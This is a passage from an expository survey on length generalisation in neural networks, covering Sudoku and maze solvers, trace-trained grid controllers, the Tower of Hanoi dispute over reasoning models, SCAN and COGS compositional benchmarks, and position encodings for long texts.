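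In *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models*, Freinschlag, Bertram and colleagues (2026) trained HRM, TRM and a model of their own on 9 × 9 Sudokus, then tested them on other sizes without further training. HRM and TRM solved 64 and 72 per cent of new 9 × 9 puzzles but no 4 × 4 puzzles. HRM filled in only 29 per cent of the empty 4 × 4 cells correctly, barely more than the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four digits. Neither model could accept larger puzzles, because both learn a separate vector for each symbol and had none for numbers above 9.

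The new model represents every digit with the same vector and marks separately which digit is in which cell. It therefore treats all digits alike and can accept new ones. It solved 94 per cent of 9 × 9 puzzles and 95 per cent of 4 × 4 puzzles. It solved none of the 216 puzzles measuring 16 × 16 or the 42 measuring 25 × 25, but it correctly filled in 52 per cent of the empty cells in the 16 × 16 puzzles and 31 per cent in the 25 × 25 puzzles, far more than guessing would achieve.

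These tests used 16 rounds of computation at every size. On 9 × 9 puzzles, increasing the number of rounds from 16 to 128 raised the new model's accuracy from 94 to 99 per cent. More rounds might also help with larger puzzles, but Freinschlag and colleagues do not report trying this.

### Wrong steps and false stops

Running a layer more times repeats whatever step the network has learned. *Beyond the Training Horizon* examines a favourable case, in which looped transformers train on knowledge-graph questions of up to 12 steps.

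This 2026 paper finds that one design keeps selecting the next relation and moving to the next entity in the same way beyond the twelfth step. But the breadth-first search networks that marked every node as reached also repeated a learned step, which failed only after many repetitions. *DART* (2026) attributes failures on harder problems to invalid solutions vastly outnumbering valid ones. It changes the training and keeps the same repeated block and stopping rule.

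A network that settles on an answer does not have to stop at an exact moment, but it still needs enough steps. The maze networks of Etcheverry and colleagues ran for 2,000 steps at 59 × 59 and 13,000 at 201 × 201, which is 6.5 times as many steps for a maze 3.4 times as wide. Settling also does not guarantee that the answer is right. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) reports that HRM can be drawn towards stable but wrong answers on Sudokus and 30 × 30 mazes, even though these puzzles are no larger than the ones it trained on.

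## Learning a procedure from its written-out steps

The looped networks had to learn a useful step from final answers alone. If the training data also gives the correct result of every step, a network can learn the step directly. The step can stay the same size however long the problem is, but the network must still find the right inputs each time and repeat the step many times without error.

In early experiments reported in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned language models to write out their steps in a scratchpad, the early name for a chain of thought. The models still generalised poorly to longer problems. Scratchpads worked better when the model's input also included a few worked examples. Later work changed what the steps contain and where the network keeps its intermediate results.

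### A controller that reads one cell at a time

The longest error-free runs come from *Differentiable Exact Learning*, in which a small recurrent network, the controller, moves around a grid of cells that can grow without limit. At each step, it reads the symbol in its current cell, writes a symbol there, and then moves or stops. A training trace lists these three things for every step. For example, a program that flips each bit of the string 10 produces this trace:

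| Step | Symbol read | Symbol written | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Right |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | Right |
| 3 | Blank | Blank | Stop |

The traces come from hand-designed programs and leave out the programs' internal state. An addition trace shows which digits the program writes but not when it is holding a carry, so the controller has to learn what to remember.

The controller's memory is a list of d numbers, which it updates in the same way as Mohri's component for storing carries. At each step, the current symbol also selects two matrices that turn the old memory into scores for the symbols the controller could write and the moves it could make. The controller then chooses the highest-scoring symbol and move. With k symbols and r moves, it has kd(k + d + r) + d parameters. The main model has 4,335 parameters, with d = 15, k = 9 and r = 8.

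This model learned to run other programs. The grid contains the input and rule table of a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The controller looks up the rule that applies, carries it out on the input and returns to the table. It trained on 75 traces from five programs, with inputs of at most 5 symbols. In tests on 500-symbol inputs with ten programs, five of them new, it chose the correct action at every step. Copying a string took the most steps, 15,316,822, because the program repeatedly crosses the tape, while flipping 500 bits took fewer than 10,000.

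Arithmetic controllers ran even longer. After training on sums of up to 3 digits, some correctly added two 5,000-digit numbers, all nines, which takes 50,070,010 steps. In all these tests, the controller received the symbols from the correct trace, so it never had to continue from its own mistakes. But a single wrong action counted as failure, so a controller that passed would also have completed the run on its own, apart from possible differences in rounding.

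### What the grid and the traces supply

Much of the success comes from the grid, which holds the input so that the controller doesn't have to memorise it. The traces train the controller to reach the digits it needs, which is the hardest part of addition for ordinary transformers. In the main experiment, three special symbols also serve as bookmarks that let the controller jump between the tape and the rule table. Two standard recurrent designs matched the controller's results on binary addition and multiplication when trained with the same kind of grid and traces, so the success does not depend on one particular controller.

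More than one rule fits the traces, as was true of short strings for parity. The researchers built a faulty 14-state controller that reproduces every trace for binary sums of up to 3 digits but stops too early on longer sums. The correct program has 11 states. A variant of the model had enough memory to represent the faulty rule, yet it passed the 5,000-digit tests in five of six training configurations. Training therefore seems to favour the general rule, but nobody has fully explained why.

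Success also depended on the training schedule. In decimal multiplication, only two of nine schedules passed at 1,000 digits. In binary addition, all nine passed on random 5,000-digit numbers, but only five also passed when each number repeated a single digit, which can produce very long carries. Testing only on random sums would therefore have missed errors that remained even with every step supervised.

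Testing cannot show that a controller works on inputs of every length, so the researchers extracted lists of states and rules from trained controllers. They proved that eight of the extracted controllers are correct for valid inputs of any length. The proofs apply to the neural networks themselves only under further assumptions about the networks' internal states, which experiments support but do not prove.

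### Why a fixed memory needs repeated tool use

Recurrent networks need some form of external memory if the number of possible answers keeps growing with the input. Suppose a network's state holds 100 bits. Once it has read the question, everything it writes depends only on that state, so it can give at most 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) different answers, which is too few for sums of 40-digit numbers.

Malach, Saremi and colleagues (2025) turn this argument into a theorem in *To Infinity and Beyond*. A chain of thought does not remove the limit, because the network generates it from the same state. A single call to an external tool does not remove it either, because the reply has to pass through that state before the network writes its answer. For random sums, the error approaches 100 per cent as the numbers get longer.

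This limit does not apply if the network can keep issuing commands to a tool and reading the replies. A second theorem states that, for any task a computer can solve, there are training traces from which a simple learner generalises to every greater length with as little error as desired. In the proof, the tool is a memory with a pointer that moves left or right, which lets the network imitate a Turing machine. Such a machine has only finitely many combinations of state and symbol, and long enough training examples contain most of the ones that matter. But the learner in the proof matches strings against its training data, so the theorem does not cover ordinary neural network training.

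The experiments used ordinary training on traces of suitable algorithms, including the tool commands. One task was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The table shows the largest size at which accuracy exceeded 5 per cent, with the accuracy at that size in brackets. Pythia is a transformer.

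| Task | Largest size in training | Mamba | LSTM | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying by a 1-digit number | 10 digits | 1,000 (100%) | 500 (100%) | 20 (79%) |
| Multiplying by a 2-digit number | 10 digits | 1,000 (100%) | 100 (100%) | 14 (12%) |
| Evaluating a network of logical operations | 10 nodes | 1,000 (98%) | 1,000 (100%) | 1,000 (5%) |
| Tower of Hanoi | 8 disks | 12 (49%) | 8 (100%) | 8 (100%) |

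The Hanoi result is more impressive than it looks, because n disks require 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Twelve disks take 4,095 moves, about 16 times as many as eight. But the result came from the best of ten training runs, and results varied greatly between runs.

Malach and colleagues also fine-tuned 1.4-billion-parameter versions of Mamba and Pythia to fix a bug that ran through several files of a program, training them on programs of up to 16 files. When both models imitated an existing coding agent, Pythia did better on small programs, but Mamba remained more accurate on larger ones. Mamba lost this advantage when the training examples instead printed all the files once and then made all the changes, as the first theorem would predict.

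### Finding the right step in a long text

A transformer can instead write out its steps as text, but it then has to find the relevant ones again. To track a changing state, it must find the latest state and the next action. Huang and colleagues prove that how well a one-layer transformer learns to do this depends on how the actions connect the states.

In the easier case, exactly one action leads from any given state to any other, which mathematicians call a simply transitive action. On a clock with six hours, for example, only "add 3" leads from 2 to 5. The harder case is following one object through rearrangements of five, where 24 of the 120 possible rearrangements move an object from first place to third.

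In the easier case, training on short problems lets the network solve problems of length dᶜ, where d is the greatest length the theory allows and c is between 0 and 1. In the harder case, the network generalises only to a constant multiple of the training length, because irrelevant items draw attention away from relevant ones. Experiments with a six-state cycle and with rearrangements of five objects showed the same contrast.

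The difference depends partly on what the steps record. If each step lists the positions of all five objects, exactly one rearrangement turns any list into any other, which is the easier case. Recording all five positions could therefore help, although each step would then have 120 possible results instead of five.

### Broad tasks and deep tasks

Written steps can also make results worse. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) fine-tuned language models to judge whether statements in propositional logic are true. Some wrote a proof before answering, while others answered directly. All were trained on statements whose proofs were no longer than the median and tested on statements with longer proofs.

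The researchers compared four families of statements by breadth and depth. Breadth is the number of different statements of a given size, counting those that differ only in variable names as the same. Depth is the number of distinct stages in the proof, including any dead ends in the search for it. The family of all propositional statements and the family of those that use only "implies" were broad and fairly shallow. The other two families were narrow. In one, the task is to determine whether a statement appears in a list joined by "or". The other uses versions of the pigeonhole principle, that if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole must contain at least two pigeons, and was the deepest of the four.

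Writing a proof generally helped on the broad families, especially for larger models. On the narrow ones, answering directly worked better, by as much as 50 percentage points for a 7-billion-parameter model on the pigeonhole statements. Tong and colleagues found that models that wrote proofs made fewer wrong true-or-false judgements overall, but often failed to reach an answer on deep tasks. These models also sometimes gave the right answer after an invalid proof, so accuracy on the final answer does not show that a model has learned to prove statements.

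A similar reversal occurred in a simpler task. Given that A implies B and B implies C, a model had to judge whether A implies C. Breadth was the number of separate chains of implications, and depth was their length.

Length alone cannot explain why long proofs do harm, since the grid controllers completed millions of steps. The controllers read one cell at a time, whereas a language model has to work with everything it has written so far. But in the tool-use experiments, a transformer that could attend only to a fixed window of recent tokens also failed to generalise, so the growing text is probably not the only problem.

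### Puzzles without a supplied procedure

All these methods need someone who can write out the steps. Large reasoning models, which are language models trained by reinforcement learning to produce long chains of thought, have to choose the steps themselves. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested several of these models on increasingly large versions of the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. Accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size, which varied by model and puzzle. Near that point, the models began to write shorter reasoning, although most were well below their length limits.

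On the Tower of Hanoi, the models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. They failed at about the same size even when they were given the algorithm. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the failures on the experiments instead. A full list of moves for 15 disks would take about 330,000 tokens, far more than the output limits he considered, 64,000 and 100,000 tokens. Some models wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short. In another puzzle, River Crossing, pairs of people must cross a river by boat under rules about who may be together. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet the original tests counted these cases as failures. Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the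 15-disk puzzle, and they nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran few trials.

Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible crossings and the largest Hanoi puzzles in a revised version of their paper. They pointed out that models already failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. In the Hanoi puzzle with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around the 40th of 255, which is too early for a limit on length to explain.

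The two sides' Tower of Hanoi results are compatible. A model that writes a program to solve the puzzle can produce the procedure, but it may not have discovered it, since solutions are widely published. Models also failed when they were given the algorithm, so having the procedure was not enough for them to carry it out step by step.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether output length explained the failures by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they began to struggle at four disks, often making legal moves that shifted the same disks back and forth.

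On River Crossing, by contrast, the model reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four, which take up to 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where few sequences of moves work. Those failures look more like trouble finding a solution than trouble carrying one out.

### Carrying out a known plan

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested models on a task that required no planning. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then supplied words and asked for a running total. If each step succeeds with probability p and errors are never corrected, a model has an even chance of completing about ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. That is 69 steps at 99 per cent accuracy and 693 at 99.9 per cent, so a small improvement in accuracy per step lets a model complete much longer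 tasks.

In practice, accuracy per step also declined as the task went on. Qwen3-32B, answering without a chain of thought, was nearly perfect on the first step, but its chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 steps. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier answers. Accuracy at step 100 was below its starting level even when every earlier answer was correct, and it fell further as they inserted more wrong ones. Earlier mistakes also lowered the accuracy of larger models, but not of models that reasoned before answering. In a test of how many steps a model could complete in a single response, GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432.

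*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) likewise attributes the Hanoi collapse to the build-up of small random errors. In its tests, models had to give the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle with randomly labelled disks, and their accuracy fell with the number of moves roughly as the paper's error model predicted. But a constant error rate per move does not explain all the earlier results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before the 50th move with twelve disks.

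A model trained on correct moves does not necessarily learn how to choose them. In *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026) trained models on the shortest solutions to four puzzles. A fine-tuned T5 language model solved 81 per cent of out-of-distribution block-stacking puzzles, but no model solved any River Crossing puzzle in any condition. A list of correct crossings does not show which other crossings would have led to a dead end.

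### Reasoning models in late 2026

Newer models can complete much longer plans without tools. In *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*, Cheng and Ling (2026) gave seven models 4 × 4 sliding puzzles and asked for the shortest complete solution in one response. The table covers puzzles whose shortest solutions take 10 to 40 moves. Economy is the length of the shortest solution divided by the length of the model's plan, averaged over successful plans.

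| Model | Plans with only legal moves | Legal plans that reach the goal | Economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 100% | 100% | 0.830 |
| Fable 5 | 100% | 100% | 0.807 |
| Opus 5.5 | 100% | 100% | 0.745 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 98.2% | 85.7% | 0.541 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 96.6% | 58.0% | 0.615 |

The three strongest models also solved every puzzle that needed 50 or 60 moves, but their plans became much longer than necessary. On average, Astra used about 71 extra moves and Opus 5.5 about 99. All three models could find and carry out a solution at every length tested, but usually not the shortest one. The lengths of the puzzles and plans in their training data are unknown, so these results are not strictly evidence of length generalisation.

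The weaker models mostly made legal moves but often failed to reach the goal. At 40 moves, 32 per cent of Haiku 4.5's legal plans reached it, down from 80 per cent at 10 moves. The model may have chosen a bad route, or it may have lost track of the numbered tiles. A move is illegal only if it takes the blank space off the board or into a blocked cell, so a model can be wrong about where every numbered tile is and still make legal moves.

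A model that succeeds on one kind of long puzzle may fail on another. *LongPuzzleBench* (2026) tests models on visual puzzles that they operate through a computer interface. Performance fell as the puzzles required more moves. In a nut-sorting puzzle, GPT-6 Astra needed 65 changes to the stacks, while a human player starting from the same position needed 431. But in a bolt-unscrewing puzzle, no model completed more than four of the eight hard levels in a single attempt, while the human completed all eight.

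## Commands with an unmarked grammar

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a dataset that pairs English-like commands with the actions that carry them out. A network has to infer the rules from these examples, whereas a puzzle such as the Tower of Hanoi comes with its rules stated. SCAN uses 13 words and six actions. Its grammar produces 20,910 commands of up to nine words, and each command has exactly one correct sequence of up to 48 actions.

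In the command "jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice", "around left" means turning left and then doing the action, four times in all, and "opposite right" means turning right twice before the action.

| Part of the command | Actions | Number of actions |
|---|---|---|
| jump left | LTURN JUMP | 2 |
| jump around left | LTURN JUMP, four times | 8 |
| jump around left twice | LTURN JUMP, eight times | 16 |
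| walk opposite right | RTURN RTURN WALK | 3 |
| walk opposite right thrice | RTURN RTURN WALK, three times | 9 |
| Whole command | The 16 jumping actions, then the 9 walking actions | 25 |

With "after" in place of "and", the walking actions would come first.

SCAN's rule for turning commands into actions is as exact as the rule for addition, but nothing in a command marks which words belong together. In "jump around left twice", "twice" applies to the whole phrase "jump around left". In "run and look twice", it applies only to "look", so the answer is RUN LOOK LOOK. A network trained on SCAN has to work out the grouping itself, without the shared position labels that mark which digits an addition network should combine.

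### Training on short action sequences

Lake and Baroni tested longer outputs by training recurrent networks on the 16,990 commands that need at most 22 actions and testing them on the 3,920 that need 24 to 48. The best design got 20.8 per cent right. When they instead chose 80 per cent of all commands at random for training, the best design got 99.8 per cent of the rest right. Training on only 4 per cent of the commands still gave about 93 per cent accuracy.

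On the length split, the network that did best across all the experiments succeeded mostly on the shortest test outputs, and only when the command had eight or nine words. The longest outputs in training had also come from commands of that length. The four-word command "jump around left thrice" needs 24 actions, a combination unlike anything in the training set.

### Learning where to stop

Part of this failure comes from how the network learns when to stop, rather than from the grammar. A network normally ends its answer by writing an end-of-sequence symbol. In the length split, no training answer has more than 22 actions, so the network can learn to write that symbol at a familiar position instead of when it has carried out the command.

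Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020), in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, trained networks without the end-of-sequence symbol and used the correct answers to decide where to cut off each output. An LSTM trained this way scored 61 per cent on the length split, against 16 per cent for an ordinary LSTM. Applying the same cut-off method to the ordinary LSTM raised its score only to 18 per cent. Once that network favoured stopping, its state tended to stay the same, so its later actions were wrong too. The method raised an ordinary transformer's score from 0 to 53 per cent, so the transformer's main problem was stopping too early.

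This experiment separates the two problems but is not a practical remedy, because a network without the symbol cannot determine when to stop. In German-to-English translation, leaving out the symbol did not consistently help. Newman and colleagues suspect that ordinary sentences contain other clues to their length.

*The Devil is in the Detail* (Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) found that relative position encodings largely solve the stopping problem in transformers. But the length split also leaves a grammatical pattern out of training. Walking, running, jumping or looking "around left thrice" or "around right thrice" takes 24 actions, more than the training limit allows, yet about 80 per cent of the test commands contain this pattern. Both groups therefore repeated the test with higher limits on the training outputs. The table gives median accuracy in per cent. Both transformers apply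 the same layer repeatedly.

| Longest training output | LSTM | LSTM without end symbol, cut off correctly | Transformer, absolute positions | Transformer, relative positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 actions | 16 | 61 | 2 | 20 |
| 25 actions | 26 | 54 | 14 | 71 |
| 26 actions | 61 | 83 | 21 | 100 |
| 30 actions | 60 | 90 | 6 | 100 |
| 40 actions | 85 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

With training outputs of up to 40 actions, accuracy was either 0 or 100 per cent, depending on the position encoding. With the original limit of 22, the relative encoding reached only 20 per cent, about the share of test commands that do not contain the pattern missing from training. The LSTM without an end symbol scored 61 per cent, so it must have handled the pattern correctly in some commands.

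### Stopping training too early

The choice of when to stop training can also hide what a network can learn. *COGS* (2020) introduced a test in which networks translate English sentences into logical formulas. For "A hedgehog ate the cake", the formula records an eating event, with the hedgehog as the eater and the cake as the thing eaten. The original transformer scored 35 per cent on the out-of-distribution test. The researchers had stopped training it when its results on familiar kinds of sentence no longer improved.

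Csordás and colleagues raised the score to 65 per cent by training the same network for longer. Changing other training settings, including the relative size of word and position vectors, brought it to 81 per cent. All the networks were almost perfect on familiar kinds of sentence, so results on those sentences could not be used to choose the best version, just as results on short sums could not be used for addition.

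An overall COGS score is a poor measure of how well a network handles longer or deeper sentences. Of the 21 types of test sentence, 18 put new words into familiar structures and only three have new structures. If every type counts equally, a network that fails on all the new structures can still score 86 per cent. *ReCOGS* (2023) reports that incidental details of how the formulas are written also strongly affect the results.

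### What each remedy supplies

The most direct remedy is to build in the operations that the grammar uses. *Compositional Generalization via Neural-Symbolic Stack Machines* (2020) connects a network to a machine that can store, join and repeat sequences. For "run and walk twice", the network has to choose to repeat WALK and then join the result to RUN, and the machine carries out both operations. Csordás and colleagues report that hybrids of this kind reach 100 per cent on SCAN, but that methods inspired by SCAN have brought limited gains on other datasets. The designer needs to know that answers consist of joined and repeated pieces, though not what each word means.

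In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) gave a transformer practice in learning grammars, an approach called meta-learning. The transformer trained on 100,000 small tasks, each with its own randomly generated grammar. In each task, it read 14 examples and then had to follow new instructions. On a grammar it had not practised, 82.4 per cent of its sampled answers were correct. The figure was 77.8 per cent when the answer had to be longer than any in the examples.

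This is only weak evidence of length generalisation. The practice tasks had outputs of up to eight symbols, so an answer could be longer than any output in the 14 examples without being longer than the outputs in training. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works when a new task resembles the practice tasks.

For SCAN and COGS, Lake and Baroni shuffled the meanings of words of the same type instead of inventing new grammars. Errors fell below 1 per cent on tests of new words and new word combinations, but were 100 per cent on SCAN's length split and the three COGS test types with new structures. Shuffling gives a network practice with new meanings, but not with longer outputs or deeper sentences. Practice with suitable invented grammars might do better, but Lake and Baroni left that for later work.

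In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) used a language model without further training. Their first prompt gives eight examples of splitting a command into parts. For instance, "look around right thrice and walk" becomes "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk". A second prompt gives 14 examples of translating commands into actions. The model then translates the parts in order and can reuse its earlier answers.

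With this method, a version of GPT-3 scored 99.7 per cent on the length split. It scored 16.2 per cent when it was given the same 14 translations but did not split the commands, so the translations alone were not enough. Two weaker models scored 76.0 and 60.7 per cent when they split the commands.

The model also had less to write than earlier networks, because it wrote "LOOK" * 2 for two looks and a program expanded such expressions into full action sequences. Nearly half of the 13 errors involved the wrong number of repetitions. In one, the model repeated a turn and a run nine times instead of 12.

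Splitting also helps when no program shortens the output. In another task, the model had to join the last letters of the words in a list, after seeing examples with two and three words. With splitting, accuracy fell from 94 per cent on four words to 74 per cent on 12. With an ordinary chain of thought, it fell from 84 to 32 per cent. Most of the errors with splitting were dropped or added letters, so the model usually had the right procedure but sometimes made mistakes carrying it out.

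These are the results for the original SCAN length split:

| Method | Accuracy | What a person had to know beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Best recurrent network | 20.8% | Nothing about the grammar |
| Stack machine | 100% | That answers consist of joined and repeated pieces |
| Practice with shuffled meanings | 0% | Which words are of the same type |
| Splitting prompt | 99.7% | The whole grammar |

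Zhou and colleagues wrote their 14 translations to cover everything a SCAN command can mean. Eight splitting examples were enough because the grammar has only 20 rules, as *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) points out. Few people could write such a complete set of examples for ordinary English.

Training larger pretrained networks on examples from the length split is not enough to solve it. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) fine-tuned two language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, which scored 18.4 and 11.9 per cent. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers as a whole raised the best scores to 22.7 and 23.4 per cent, with the largest gains on outputs only slightly longer than those in training. Both models are small by current standards, so the strongest models may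 do better.

### More deeply nested sentences

*SLOG* (Li, Donatelli and colleagues, 2023) extends COGS with 17 types of unfamiliar sentence structure, six of which test nesting. The hardest nesting is centre embedding, as in "The cat that the dog that the boy saw chased meowed". The verbs come in the reverse order of their subjects, so a reader has to keep all three subjects in mind before reaching the first verb.

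The table gives the percentage of correct formulas for sentences nested 5 to 12 levels deep, and for all 17 types together. T5 and LLaMA are pretrained transformers. The other three systems use grammatical types, which specify what each word can combine with.

| Sentences | T5 | LLaMA | AM-Parser | Learned local rule | Directed grammar rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested phrases ("beside a car") | 16.6 | 20.6 | 100 | 100 | 97.8 |
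| Nested "that" clauses | 5.3 | 12.1 | 100 | 100 | 64.8 |
| Centre embedding | 0 | 0 | 99.5 | 100 | 99.3 |
| All 17 types | 40.6 | 40.1 | 70.8 | 67.3 | 90.7 |

In AM-Parser, a network assigns a type to each word, and hand-written rules combine the words. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) argues that generalising to new structures requires this kind of system.

*Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (Wei, 2026) replaced the hand-written rules with a learned one that updates each word's representation from those of its immediate neighbours. The network applies this rule up to 60 times. As with mazes, repeating a local step worked on much larger inputs, and the network was perfect at every tested depth.

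The same network failed completely on some other structures. In the training data, phrases such as "beside a car" describe only grammatical objects, and the network got every test sentence wrong when such a phrase described the subject. Results on two sentence types were mixed, but when Wei sorted them by grammatical pattern, accuracy on each pattern was either 100 per cent or zero. The network had learned to repeat familiar combinations to any tested depth, but not to form these new ones.

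The learned rule is only a partial answer to the argument for built-in grammar. Wei derived the training targets from a grammar and showed the network the result of combining the words, which is a form of step-by-step supervision. So a person still supplied the grammar, through the labels instead of the architecture.

The highest score comes from a system in *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (Wei, 2026), which uses fixed rules that specify whether a word combines with a phrase on its left or its right. The system scored 75.9 per cent with the same pretrained language network as AM-Parser and 90.7 per cent with a stronger network. The largest gains were on nested sentences. The rules work at any depth, so the remaining errors on deeply nested sentences come almost entirely from the network assigning wrong types to words.

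Training can also bias a model towards grammatical structure without built-in rules. *Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations* (2024) trained T5 to apply artificial grammatical transformations to sentences, which improved its accuracy on deep centre embedding by 8 or 14 percentage points, depending on the version.

### Language models and centre embedding

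T5 and LLaMA are old models, and translating into formulas is an unusual task. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) tests newer models with ordinary questions about sentences with one to six levels of centre embedding. Half the sentences describe unlikely events, such as a mailman seating a waiter, so a model cannot answer questions about them by guessing from what usually happens.

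Without reasoning, the accuracy of DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from about 80 per cent at one level to between 24 and 52 per cent at six. These are Claude's scores on the easiest questions, which ask who did what:

| Levels | Likely events, no reasoning | Unlikely events, no reasoning | Likely events, with reasoning | Unlikely events, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
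| 1 | 99.2% | 95.4% | 100% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 84.1% | 66.9% | 97.9% | 93.4% |
| 6 | 80.9% | 43.0% | 94.6% | 91.9% |

Without reasoning, Claude apparently relied more on plausibility as the grammar became harder. With reasoning, it lost little accuracy even at six levels of nesting. On the hardest questions, which ask about causes and consequences, it scored only about 60 per cent at that depth. But when the events were unlikely, it scored no better on these questions at one level, so nesting was not the only difficulty. Much stronger models have appeared since and may well score higher.

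### Prior knowledge in people

People also bring prior knowledge to tasks like SCAN, which is one reply to the objection that a prompt containing its grammar reveals the answer. Lake and Baroni asked 29 people to guess, without any examples, what invented instructions meant. Seventeen followed the same three assumptions: each word stands for one symbol, the symbols keep the order of the words, and different instructions have different meanings. Such assumptions narrow the possible rules, as the limit to two-state machines did for parity. Lake and Baroni add that people need years of education to master mathematics, logic and programming.

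Preparation also affects comparisons between people and models. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reviews experiments in which transformers, given no examples, did worse than chance on long nested sentences, while people generally did better. In a later experiment, a model with 70 billion parameters had a few example sentences in its prompt and outperformed people on almost all the nested structures.

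The reply is therefore right that a network trained only on SCAN is a poor match for an educated adult. But not all prior knowledge is equivalent. People's assumptions are general, and they sometimes mislead. In Lake and Baroni's main experiment, 25 people learned an invented grammar from 14 examples and got 80.7 per cent of new instructions right. About a quarter of their errors came from translating every word as a single symbol, even when the word stood for an operation. The participants had to work out the grammar, whereas the splitting prompt for SCAN already contains it. The transformer trained on invented grammars is closer to their situation, because its training did not include the grammar in the test.

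There is also little evidence that people can handle very long outputs. In the same experiment, people got 72.5 per cent right when the answer was longer than any in the examples, but these answers were far shorter than SCAN's longest, and the examples stayed on the screen. In their earlier paper, Lake and Baroni doubted that even people could generalise to very long action sequences. Madhusudan and colleagues tested 24 volunteers on one centre-embedded sentence each. When the sentences described likely events, accuracy fell from 83 per cent at one level of embedding to 39 per cent at three, then rose to 72 per cent at four. With only three people per sentence, these differences could easily be due to chance.

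## Ordinary text longer than the training texts

To predict the next word of an ordinary text, a model has to find the relevant earlier words without a grammar or a column rule to locate them. Golowich and colleagues point out that position coupling works only if the designer can fix every token's label in advance, including those of tokens the model has yet to write. A designer can do this for a 20-digit sum but not for a 20-page story, so Cho and colleagues confined the method to tasks with explicit structure. Language models need more general priors, such as the assumption that nearby words usually matter more than distant ones, but these narrow down the relevant words much less than a shared column label does.

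### Low perplexity without distant information

A model trained on texts of 2,000 tokens can predict longer texts fairly well if it uses only the latest 2,000 tokens for each prediction and ignores the rest. Its perplexity can then stay low at any length. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability that the model gives to the correct token, so a perplexity of 15 is equivalent to choosing among 15 equally likely tokens.

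*Forgetting Curve* (2024) gives an example from Transformer-XL, an older language model. The test compares how well a model predicts a passage that appeared earlier in the text with how well it predicts one that did not. Beyond about 1,000 tokens, the earlier copy no longer improved the prediction, but the model's perplexity kept falling at much greater lengths.

Passkey retrieval measures the use of distant information more directly. The researcher hides a random five-digit number in a long text and asks the model for it. Nearby words give no clue to the number, so a model that ignores the distant text will fail. But the test requires only one lookup, so a model can pass it without being able to combine several distant facts.

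*A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) describes several studies in which perplexity on long texts did not predict how well different models understood them. But when researchers used various methods to extend a single model, LLaMA2-7B, to longer texts, the versions with lower perplexity also tended to do better on long-context tasks. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) found little correlation between training error and long-context ability.

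### Distance penalties, rescaled rotations and skipped labels

ALiBi's distance penalty, introduced in 2021, was an early method for running language models on texts longer than those in training. With a penalty of 0.1 per token of distance, a token 100 places back loses 10 points from its attention score, which makes its weight about 22,000 times smaller than it would be with no penalty. Adding text further back than that therefore changes the head's weighted average very little. This keeps predictions stable but makes distant information hard to use in any head with a steep penalty.

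Rotary encoding has no such penalty, but longer texts can produce angles that did not occur in training. For example, one pair of numbers in each vector might make a full turn every 10 tokens and another every 20,000. In training texts of 4,000 tokens, the fast pair turns 400 times, while the slow pair turns only 72 degrees. In a text of 16,000 tokens, the slow pair reaches 288 degrees, and every angle above 72 degrees is new to the model.

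Position interpolation divides every position by the same number. Dividing by four turns position 16,000 into 4,000, so the slow pair stays within 72 degrees. But it also reduces the angle between neighbouring tokens in the fast pair from 36 degrees to 9, which makes nearby positions harder to distinguish. NTK-aware scaling avoids much of this loss by slowing the slow rotations most and leaving the fast ones almost unchanged. YaRN combines the two ideas and adjusts how sharply attention concentrates. According to *Out-of-Length Scene Text Recognition* (2026), YaRN reportedly works better than either method alone.

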